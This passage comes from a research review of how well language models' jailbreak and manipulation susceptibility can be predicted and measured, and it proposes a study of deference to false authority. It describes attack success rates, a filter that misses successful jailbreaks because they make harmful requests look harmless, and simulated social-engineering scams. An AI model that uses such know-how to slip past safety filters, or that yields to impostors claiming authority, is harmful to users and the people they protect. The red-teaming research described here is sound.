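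Comparisons between developers point the other way. Claude models were the best or nearly the best in both competitions, in *Fraud-R1*, and in Microsoft's market, which suggests that something in their training helps against several kinds of manipulation. But the versions differed from test to test, and Microsoft's market included models from few developers.

None of these studies measures resistance to jailbreaks and to fraud separately on the same models, with plain requests as a baseline for each. Such a study would also need to record how well each model does the work when nobody interferes. Otherwise, a model that avoids being cheated only because it is confused would look like a careful one.

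## Can answers to harmless questions predict which models will be jailbroken?

If a model's answers to harmless questions predicted how often attacks on it succeed, that would be good evidence of a lasting disposition, because the answers would come from conversations in which nobody was attacking. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) come close to testing this in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They measure how similar models' answers are, without starting from a named trait such as agreeableness, and assume that models with similar answers will have similar attack success rates.

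### From answers to a map of models

Helm and colleagues took 2,622 messages from a jailbreak benchmark, which they call probes. The probes fall into 11 harmful categories and one harmless category. They sent them to 82 models from 24 developers, and 79 of the models gave complete enough answers to use for prediction. The method works as follows:

1. Send the same probes to every model.
2. Turn each answer into a vector (a list of numbers), using a separate model that gives similar texts similar vectors.
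3. Calculate the distance between every two models from their answers.
4. Place the models in a space with eight dimensions so that the distances between them fit as closely as possible, much as one could redraw a map from a table of distances between cities.
5. Predict a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its nearest neighbours, for example by averaging the nearest five.

The distance in the third step is:

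distance = √(sum of squared distances between the two models' answer vectors ÷ number of probes)

Here is an invented example with three models, two probes and vectors of only two numbers.

| Model | Answer to first probe | Answer to second probe | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 20% |
| B | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | unknown |
| C | (6, 2) | (3, 6) | 60% |

A's and B's answers are 1 apart on both probes, so the distance between the models is √((1 + 1) ÷ 2) = 1. A and C are √((25 + 25) ÷ 2) = 5 apart, and B and C are 4 apart. The models can be placed on a line that preserves these distances exactly, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 5. B's nearest neighbour is A, so the predicted rate for B is 20%.

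Only the last step uses attack results. The map is based on what the models wrote, regardless of whether a judge counted it as a successful attack.

### How well the map predicts

Helm and colleagues split the 79 models at random 200 times, each time treating 50 as already tested and 29 as new. One task was to identify the most susceptible quarter of models. They scored this by average precision, which is higher when the susceptible models are ranked nearer the top. For example, if three models are susceptible and they rank first, second and fourth, the shares of correct picks at those points are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which average 0.92. Because a quarter of the models in the actual task count as susceptible, a random ranking would score about 0.25.

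With 50 probes, a new model's position on the map gave an average precision of 0.87. Adding the share of those probes that had worked on the model raised average precision to 0.94.

The 0.94 is weak evidence that answers to harmless questions can predict jailbreaks, impressive as it is. The 50 probes came from all the categories, so about nine in ten were harmful. The combined method also gave 84% of the weight to the sampled attack results and 16% to the position. At that point, adding the position to the sampled results cut the average error in the predicted rate by 0.3 percentage points.

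The position helps much more when few attack results are available. With five probes, it cut the average error by 5.2 points, and the position alone identified susceptible models better than the sampled results did (0.67 against 0.59). With five or more probes, the combined method also beat simply predicting the average rate of the developer's other models.

Helm and colleagues call the outcome susceptibility, but it is an attack success rate with no plain-request baseline.

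### Comparison with a Rasch model

Helm and colleagues also compared the map with a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing. It gives each test-taker one ability and each question one difficulty. For jailbreaks, these become the robustness of a model and the strength of an attack:

chance of resisting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(robustness − strength))

A model with a robustness of 1 has a 50% chance of resisting an attack of strength 1, a 73% chance at strength 0, and a 12% chance at strength 3.

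To use the formula, researchers first estimate the strength of every attack from the models already tested. They then try a few attacks on a new model, find the robustness that best fits the results, and calculate how often the whole set of attacks should succeed. The Rasch estimate accounts for the strength of the attacks they happened to try. If those attacks were unusually strong, the raw share of successes would make the model look too vulnerable.

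With ten or more probes, the Rasch model did better than the position alone. With five probes, its average error was 12.5 points, and combining it with the position and the sampled results reduced the error to 10.8 points. The position therefore seems to contain some information that a few attack results don't.

The Rasch model leaves no room for dispositions that matter only for particular tactics, because it assumes that attacks have the same order of strength on every model. Jordan's results for refused requests contradict this, since the same tactic made Opus 5 more compliant and Gemini 3.1 Pro less so. The data on safety benchmarks also fit the Rasch model poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that some questions separate safe models from unsafe ones about ten times as sharply as others in the same benchmark. They therefore added a second value for each question:

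chance of a safe answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−sharpness × (ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of passing if the question's sharpness is 2, but only a 62% chance if it is 0.5. Statistical tests favoured this version on all eight benchmarks, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses it for the same reason.

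A single ability score per model was not enough either, because one factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. The benchmarks also cover truthfulness and needless refusals, so they should need more factors than jailbreaks alone would. A Rasch model can still predict a language model's average jailbreak rate well, because errors about individual attacks partly cancel out.

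### How harmless were the harmless questions?

In a separate test, Helm and colleagues made a map from each category of probes and used it to predict success rates in the other categories. The map from harmless probes did about as well as the map from the median harmful category. Every map did better than predicting the average of all models, and most did better than predicting the developer's average.

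However, these questions came from the same jailbreak benchmark, and Helm and colleagues describe them as sharing the form or style of harmful requests. On 100 of these questions, the models the team used to develop defences complied only 73% of the time according to one judge and 68% according to another. The map could therefore record refusals directly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refuse harmless look-alikes also tend to refuse harmful requests, so the prediction may depend on little more than how readily a model refuses.

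That would still be useful, because researchers could estimate a model's jailbreak rate without asking for anything harmful. But it would be much less surprising than a prediction from answers about cooking or history. Some harmless questions may not help at all. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, a factor defined largely by truthful answers was almost uncorrelated with strictness in refusing (r = .01).

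A better test would use only questions that no model refuses, such as mathematics and translation. A similar approach works to some extent for predicting ability. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) predicted models' scores on tests they had not taken from their answers to other tests. In one collection of 45 models, the average error was 7.0 points, compared with 9.6 for a method that used only scores. In another collection of 93 models, using the answers hardly helped (the average error was 10.4 points, compared with 10.5).

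### What does a position on the map stand for?

Helm and colleagues suggest that the map reflects a model's general disposition rather than its weakness to one kind of request. This fits the finding that a map built from one category predicts success rates in others. But two models could also be close together on the map for several other reasons.

Two models can have similar answers and similar jailbreak rates because they come from the same developer. The splits were random, so a new model usually had close relatives among the models already tested. For example, the collection includes three versions of GPT-4o, and predicting the jailbreak rate of one from the other two requires no insight into dispositions. Predicting more accurately than the developer's average doesn't rule out this explanation, because two versions of GPT-4o resemble each other more than either resembles OpenAI's other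 models.

Holding out all of a developer's models at once would fix this. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) did so for ability tests in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*. With four questions from a medical exam, their map predicted the full score with an average error of 9.7 points. The error was 13.1 points when they predicted the average of the other models and 17.7 when they used the score on the four questions. So similarity can be informative across developers, but the jailbreak study did not include this check.

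Helm and colleagues did run another experiment that kept the developer constant. They gave one small model, Gemma-3-4b, 100 different system prompts, which produced attack success rates from 22% to 80%. With 50 probes, the position on the map and the sampled results together identified the most susceptible quarter with an average precision of 0.86. All 100 versions had the same weights, so differences in training can't explain this result. The map position here describes the model together with its system prompt, and some of those prompts contained explicit safety rules, which would affect both the answers and the refusals.

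Across different models, shared training remains a plausible cause. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared the activations of 20 open models on 10,000 harmless prompts. They counted two models as similar if both tended to group the same prompts together. Very similar models always shared many of their weaknesses to jailbreaks, though some dissimilar models did too. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions made the two more similar, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it imitated.

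This experiment concerns whether the same attacks work on two models, not which model is more vulnerable overall, but it suggests that harmless behaviour and weaknesses to attack can have a common origin. Harmless answers could then predict jailbreaks even if no disposition such as deference were involved, just as a person's accent may predict which vaccinations she has had because both depend on where she grew up. In that case, changing a model's harmless answers might not make it harder to jailbreak.

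### Does the map just detect the wording of refusals?

The main judge in the study counted an answer as a successful attack if it was at least ten characters long and contained none of 30 stock refusal phrases. The answer vectors also reflect such phrases, because they represent the text of the answer. If two models gave equally harmless replies, but one said it couldn't help and the other changed the subject, the judge would count only the second as jailbroken. The map would probably place the two models apart because of the same difference in wording. It could then predict the judge's verdicts from refusal style, even if the models were equally robust.

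Helm and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample of 493 probes, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The average success rate was 22.6%, compared with 51.3% under the phrase-matching judge, but the two judges' rankings of the models were similar (a rank correlation of .87). The prediction results were also similar. With five probes, average precision was 0.66 using the position and 0.60 using the sampled results. The findings therefore don't depend on that list of phrases, although a reply's style can mislead a judge model too.

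The other robustness checks changed the number of dimensions and the embedding model, which turns answers into vectors. With five probes, the gain from adding the position stayed between 5.0 and 5.4 points across five embedding models. This rules out a quirk of one embedding model as the explanation, but the wording of a refusal would affect the vectors from all five. To test the effect of wording directly, researchers could replace every refusal with the same sentence before making the map, or leave out every probe that any model refused.

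Some of the refusals may not have come from the models, because the study counted blocks by the provider and empty answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 0%, but Helm and colleagues note that it mostly returned short content-filter messages. In such cases, the map and the success rate may both reflect a filter around the model.

Even with accurate predictions, a developer would not know what to change. The map's dimensions are not labelled, so two models could be close together on it because both are suspicious, both are terse, or both learned from similar data. To explain the predictions, researchers would have to find which separately measured disposition varies across the map, then change that disposition in one model and see whether its jailbreak rate changes.

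### When a valid score predicts the wrong thing

A measure can also fail as a predictor even when its meaning is clear. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a score to recognise harmful requests from a model's internal activity before it replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score was higher for the harmful request in 94% of random pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. When Luo and colleagues put both kinds of request into jailbreak form, the figure was still 80%.

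Of 100 harmful requests in jailbreak form, 27 succeeded, and these tended to score lower than the 73 that failed. A successful attack scored higher than a failed one in only 22% of the possible pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A filter based on the score, set to block about 6% of harmless requests, stopped 42% of the attacks that would have failed anyway but only four of the 27 that succeeded.

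This may be because some attacks work partly by making a harmful request look harmless to the model. The lower score then accurately reflects a weaker internal sign of harm, but it no longer means that the danger is low. The same internal activity did contain information about which attacks succeed. Luo and colleagues trained a new score on the outcomes of attacks, as Park and colleagues did for their refusal-related axis, and it ranked a successful attack above a failed one 93% of the time on requests left out of its training.

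The reversal did not appear on a Mistral model, where the original score did no better or worse than chance, perhaps because that model already granted 68% of the harmful requests when simply asked. The main result is based on only 27 successes, all identified by an automated judge. A second judge counted only 14 of them as successes, but the reversal was equally strong.

Luo and colleagues predicted which attacks would succeed on a given model, whereas Helm and colleagues predicted which models would be attacked successfully. Both approaches are open to the same mistake. Even if a test shows convincingly that one model is better than another at flagging suspicious requests, the attacks that matter most could be ones that neither model flags.

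## How can a predictor be tested without circularity?

In Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, a medical student says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. Philosophers have since used the phrase for explanations that only rename what they are supposed to explain. Critics of trait psychology make the same complaint about traits, and it can also be made about the explanation "the model was jailbroken because it is gullible".

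### When a disposition explains something

In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, Taylor separates several objections to the student's answer that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. The answer is circular if the dormitive virtue is just opium's regular effect on people, and mysterious if it is something further inside the opium, because nobody has said what that something is. The answer also doesn't explain how opium causes sleep.

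The answer still has a little value. As Taylor points out, it directs attention to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. It can also help explain why Laura falls asleep sooner than Sarah, if only Laura took a drug that causes sleep.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions describes a related argument. Calling opium dormitive means that it puts people to sleep under suitable conditions, so the link between dormitivity and sleep is one of meaning, not cause. This is a serious problem if the effect is the only evidence for the disposition, but it matters much less if someone measures the disposition in one setting and uses it to predict what happens in another. Suppose a chemist records how long each of ten powders makes mice sleep, then predicts which will work best on patients. The prediction could be wrong, so it is more than a restatement of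 what happened to the patients.

A successful prediction still wouldn't explain how the powders work. Opium works because it contains morphine, which binds to receptors in the brain. Philosophers call such a property the causal basis of a disposition, and one disposition can have several. Some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules. Two models could be equally deferential for different reasons, so a remedy that worked on one might fail on the other.

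Psychologists worked out in the 1950s what separate measurement requires. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support the test as a predictor of sweating, but anyone who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. An ambitious student might sweat over a failed exam but not over a threat to her finances, so measuring responses to a financial threat would help to separate anxiety from ambition.

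Cronbach and Meehl therefore recommend setting out a network of expected relations between the trait, other traits and observable behaviour, and then testing those relations. Researchers have to give up a claim that keeps failing these tests. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few have followed this advice, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

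### Four ways to build in the answer

A study can measure a model's trait and its susceptibility in separate conversations and still be circular. The simplest way is to define the trait by the outcome, for example with a "suspicion" score that counts how many attacks a model resists. The overlap can also be inside a formula. Shah and colleagues, who had models play characters of varying agreeableness, propose a measure called the trait-truthfulness gap:

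gap = (agreement in character − agreement as the default assistant) × (1 + agreeableness)

Suppose two characters both agree with users 10 points more often than the default assistant does, and have agreeableness scores of 0.2 and 0.8. Their gaps are 12 and 18 points, although they are equally sycophantic. The study's main correlations avoid this problem because they use the plain agreement scores, but a correlation between agreeableness and the gap would be affected.

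Shared test items are harder to notice. If the items are otherwise unrelated and vary equally, the overlap by itself produces this correlation:

correlation from overlap = shared items ÷ √(items in first test × items in second test)

Two 50-item tests that share 20 items would correlate at .40 even if they measured nothing else in common. Benchmarks with different names can share items too. Helm and colleagues note that MultiBreak, the benchmark they used, covers 154 of the 155 requests in HarmBench, another popular jailbreak benchmark. A researcher who used one for the predictor and the other for the outcome could easily believe that the two were independent. When Helm and colleagues predicted the jailbreak success rate for a new model, the questions they asked it also counted towards that rate. But they asked only 50 of the 2,622 questions, for which the formula gives a correlation of .14,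 far too little to explain their results.

A third source of circularity is using the same judge to score both the trait and the outcome. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at .63, apparently because raters' general impressions affected both. Judge models may form general impressions too. If a quirk of the judge accounts for 30% of the variance in each set of scores, the two sets will correlate at .30 even if the trait and the outcome are unrelated.

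Shah and colleagues' study has a similar weakness. Each model rated the characters' agreeableness and then played those characters, so its ratings and its acting could both reflect its own reading of the descriptions. Since 13 models rated the characters, one could instead predict how each model plays them from the other 12 models' ratings.

Finally, researchers may choose the models, items or traits after seeing the outcome. Suppose a trait and susceptibility correlate at .30 across all models, but a researcher keeps only the most and least susceptible quarters. The correlation rises to about .39. Searching through many traits is worse. If 20 traits are independent of each other and unrelated to susceptibility, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 12 models, a trait has to correlate with susceptibility at about .58 to pass, so the false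 finding would also look strong.

### Simulated scam victims

A fifth form of circularity arises when a model plays a person with a given trait. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) simulated 900 conversations in which an impostor, posing as a recruiter, a journalist or someone offering academic funding, tries to get sensitive information from a victim. An open model, Mixtral-8x22B, wrote both sides. Its instructions for the victim included a short description of someone high or low in one of the Big Five traits, which gave ten kinds of victim with 90 conversations each.

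Two people and a judge model then rated each attack as unsuccessful, partially successful or highly successful. They agreed well (.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Highly agreeable and conscientious victims were especially likely to give information away. Kumarage and colleagues compare these patterns with research on people and treat the match as evidence that the simulation captures real behaviour.

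The model was probably trained on a great deal of text about the Big Five. If it has learned that agreeable people are easy to deceive, it can write an agreeable victim who gives in, whether or not real agreeable people do. Agreement between its output and the literature would then show only that the model has learned the literature. This is especially worrying for agreeableness, because most field experiments on phishing found that it had no significant effect.

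The comparison is also too flexible. Kumarage and colleagues first cite studies that link *low* conscientiousness to vulnerability. When their own results point to high conscientiousness, they cite other work that links conscientiousness to following rules and obeying authority. Either result would have matched some of the literature, so the match is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

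Some of the descriptions also overlap with the outcome. An attack counts as partially successful if the victim keeps the information private but seems open to further contact. The description of the extraverted victim includes a love of meeting new people, so a model that follows it will tend to produce partial successes.

One check would be to ask the model, without simulating any conversations, which of the ten people an impostor would find easiest to deceive. If its ranking matched the simulated results, the conversations would have added little evidence about susceptibility. A stronger test would compare the simulation with new data on people, absent from the model's training data, especially where the new data contradict the stereotype. Even if the simulation failed both tests, the conversations could still be useful for their other purpose, testing software that detects scams.

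Experiments that tell a model to be gullible and then try to fool it have the same problem. They show how a model behaves under that instruction, but they don't show that differences in gullibility explain why some ordinary models are easier to manipulate than others.

### Keeping the two measures apart

Researchers can avoid most of these problems in practice. They should measure the predictor in conversations without any attack, using items that have no close copies in the outcome test. If the models choose between fixed answers, a simple program can count the choices, so the predictor needs no judge. Researchers should select the items by testing them on models that are not in the study.

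Two judges can still share errors. In new experiments modelled on an earlier jailbreak study, Chouldechova and colleagues compared two ways of finding the most harmful of many replies to a request. In the first, one model both picked the reply and judged it. In the second, a different model picked the reply, which lowered success rates only modestly. Using one judge twice may therefore have distorted the results little, but the two models had the same kind of training on similar data and probably made similar mistakes, so human labels are a better check.

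Researchers can preregister their study by publishing the hypothesis, the scoring, the rules for excluding models and the analysis before they collect the outcome data. This helps keep them from choosing the analysis after seeing the outcome. They can also have one team measure the trait and file the scores before another team runs the attacks.

The final test should use tactics and model families that were not used to develop the predictor. It should also hold out all of a developer's models together, so that similarities between related models don't make the predictor look more accurate than it is.

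### Several traits and several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test score as reflecting both a trait and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure related traits or because both are questionnaires. To separate these explanations, researchers have to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly with each other, and more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method. The pattern of correlations between traits should also be similar whichever method is used.

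Few of the psychological tests that Campbell and Fiske examined did well. In one example, researchers measured 57 people's attitudes to their father, their boss and their peers, using both an interview and a check-list of descriptive words. In the interview, attitudes to father and boss correlated at .64, which looks like good evidence of a general attitude to authority. The table shows how the interview scores correlated with the check-list scores.

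| Interview | Father, check-list | Boss, check-list | Peers, check-list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | .40 | .19 | .27 |
| Boss | .08 | −.10 | .11 |
| Peers | .09 | −.03 | .23 |

The interview measure of attitude to the boss did not predict the check-list measure of the same attitude (−.10). Attitudes to father and boss were almost unrelated when measured by different methods (.19 and .08). The .64 correlation therefore seems to come mostly from the interview itself. Attitudes to boss and peers correlated even more strongly in the interview (.76), although peers are not authorities.

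A model that prefers an expert's answer in a multiple-choice test may not give an expert's comments more weight when it edits a document, and a model that defers to doctors may not defer to employers. A researcher who tested only one format and one kind of authority would miss these differences.

A predictor must also measure something that other tests don't already measure. R. L. Thorndike showed in 1936 that a test of social intelligence largely measured the same abilities as a test of general mental alertness. A deference score that mostly reflected general capability would fail for the same reason.

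### What the trait adds to simpler predictors

A useful trait should improve on predictions from what is already easy to know, including a model's baseline compliance, its capability and its developer. Suppose that deference correlates with susceptibility at .40, and that capable models are both less deferential (−.50) and less susceptible (−.60). The correlation that remains after allowing for capability is:

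remaining correlation = (.40 − (−.50 × −.60)) ÷ √((1 − .50²) × (1 − .60²)) = .10 ÷ .69 = .14

Capability would then explain most of the apparent effect of deference. But such adjustments can also remove too much. If a developer's training makes all its models deferential, and their deference makes them susceptible, adjusting for developer removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

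Susceptibility is calculated by subtracting baseline compliance, so if chance makes a model's measured baseline too high, its susceptibility will come out too low. The two will therefore tend to correlate negatively even if they are unrelated. Researchers can avoid this by running the plain requests twice, then using one set of results to calculate susceptibility and the other to adjust for baseline compliance.

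The best way to separate a trait from others that usually occur with it is to change that trait. Cronbach and Meehl count such interventions as evidence about what a test measures, and repeat the warning that a test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises pupils' scores without improving their schoolwork. Training a model on questions like those in a deference test could similarly raise its score without making it more deferential elsewhere. Researchers should therefore confirm the change with a second test of a different kind, and check that capability, warmth and baseline compliance have stayed about the same. They should also train a control version of the model for just as long on similar conversations that don't involve authority.

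### How many models does a study need?

The number of models needed depends on the size of the correlation. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* with the usual 5% test, it is approximately:

models = (2.80 ÷ *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. When *r* is .30, *z* is 0.31, which gives the total of about 85 models mentioned earlier.

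These have to be *independent* models, and models from the same family are not. A standard correction for grouped data is:

effective number = models ÷ (1 + (models per family − 1) × correlation within families)

Suppose a study has 40 models in eight families of five, and the outcome correlates at .60 within families. The effective number of independent models is 40 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 12. With 12 independent models, the chance of detecting a true correlation of .30 is only about 15%. Adding more models from the same eight families hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 8 ÷ 0.6, or about 13. This formula assumes that models in the same family have nearly the same level of the trait. If the trait varies within families as much as the outcome does, the effective number is about 16, which is still far too few.

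Unreliable tests also limit the correlation, as mentioned earlier. When both the predictor and the outcome are unreliable:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of predictor × reliability of outcome)

If the true correlation is .50, and the reliabilities of the predictor and the outcome measure are .50 and .80, the observed correlation will be about .50 × √.40 = .32. Detecting a correlation of .50 takes about 29 models, but detecting .32 takes about 77. Writing more test items makes the predictor more reliable and is much easier than finding more unrelated models. Four times as many similar items would raise the predictor's reliability from .50 to .80 and the observed correlation to .40, which takes about 47 models to detect.

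The reliability of susceptibility can be surprisingly low because it is a difference between two measurements, each with its own errors. For two rates with similar spread across models:

reliability of difference = (average reliability − correlation between the rates) ÷ (1 − correlation between the rates)

If compliance scores with and without a tactic each have a reliability of .90 and correlate at .70, the difference between them has a reliability of (.90 − .70) ÷ (1 − .70), or only .67.

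### A study of deference to authority

The following design applies these remedies to the claim that models which defer more to authority in harmless matters are more easily manipulated by people who falsely claim authority.

Helm and colleagues collected 82 models from 24 developers, which is probably close to the practical limit. With a within-family correlation of .60, these count as about 33 independent models, enough to detect an observed correlation of about .47 but not one of .30. The study therefore needs both a comparison of many existing models and an experiment that changes deference in a few.

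Two tests would measure the predictor, deference to authority. The first would use the method described earlier, in which a model chooses between two answers labeled as expert and lay, and the labels are then swapped. The second would ask the model to revise harmless documents using comments from either a manager or a trainee, and measure how much more often it accepts the manager's. Each test would include several kinds of authority and at least 200 items.

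In half the items, the authority's expertise would be irrelevant to the question. In the other half it would be relevant, and deference there could just be good judgement, since it is often sensible to trust a doctor about medicine. The researchers would also measure a second trait, yielding to repeated disagreement, in both formats to show whether the deference tests measure deference specifically or a general readiness to give way.

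To measure the outcome, the study would give the models two kinds of improper request: borderline requests that they should refuse, and requests for unauthorised payments in a simulated office. Each request would have a plain version, one from someone who falsely claims authority, and a matched one from someone who claims none. The study would also test two tactics unrelated to authority, such as flattery and a false deadline. It would use 100 requests of each kind and run each a few times, because adding requests improves precision more than repeating them.

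Two judges with no role in the predictor would score the replies without seeing which version of the request the model had received. People would label a sample of each model's replies. All models would have the same limit on reply length, because length may affect the judges' errors.

**The analysis.** Before the attacks began, the researchers would publish their plan and the deference scores. They would then fit this equation to the results:

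susceptibility to authority = constant + *b* × deference + *c* × baseline compliance + *d* × capability + developer's average + error

Susceptibility is *b* percentage points higher when deference is one standard deviation higher. The researchers would also leave out each developer's models in turn and check whether including deference made the predictions for them more accurate.

Researchers would have to say in advance how large an effect would matter, for example three percentage points. If models' susceptibility varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, 33 independent models give *b* a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points. An estimate of six points would be clear evidence of an effect. An estimate of zero would be consistent with effects from −3.5 to 3.5 points, so the comparison alone could not rule out a three-point effect.

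In the experiment, researchers would train three versions of each of eight open models from different developers: one to defer more, one to defer less, and a control. All the training conversations would be harmless. Deference would have to change by at least one standard deviation, measured across ordinary models, on whichever deference test the training did not resemble. The researchers would then repeat the outcome tests on every version.

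Each trained version is compared with a control of the same model, so differences between developers can't explain the result. If the effect of training varied between models with a standard deviation of three points, testing eight models would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points on the average effect. A measured average near zero would then be good evidence against a true average effect of three points or more.

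### Which results would support or refute the claim?

The claim that deference makes models susceptible to false authority would have strong support if deference predicted this susceptibility in models from developers left out of the analysis, and if training a model to defer more or less moved its susceptibility in the same direction.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Deference predicts susceptibility to flattery and deadlines equally well | A general readiness to yield matters, not deference to authority |
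| Deference predicts compliance with plain requests but not the increase under the tactic | Deferential models are more obliging, not more susceptible |
| Deference predicts susceptibility, but changing it has no effect | The two have a common cause, such as similar training |
| Changing deference has an effect, but it does not predict differences between existing models | Existing models differ too little in deference, or other differences matter more |
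| Deference predicts jailbreaks but not improper payments, or the reverse | The claim holds for only one kind of manipulation |

Developers could still treat the third result as a warning sign, but making a model less deferential would not protect it. The fourth would suggest a possible remedy but would not help them identify which models need it.

The experiment would refute the claim, at least for models like the eight tested, if training clearly changed deference but the whole margin of error for its effect on susceptibility lay within three points of zero. A null result means much less if the deference tests disagree with each other or the training doesn't change deference. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two tests fail to correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea behind them. The published plan should therefore state how well the two deference tests must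 agree, and how much training must change their scores, before a null result counts against the claim.
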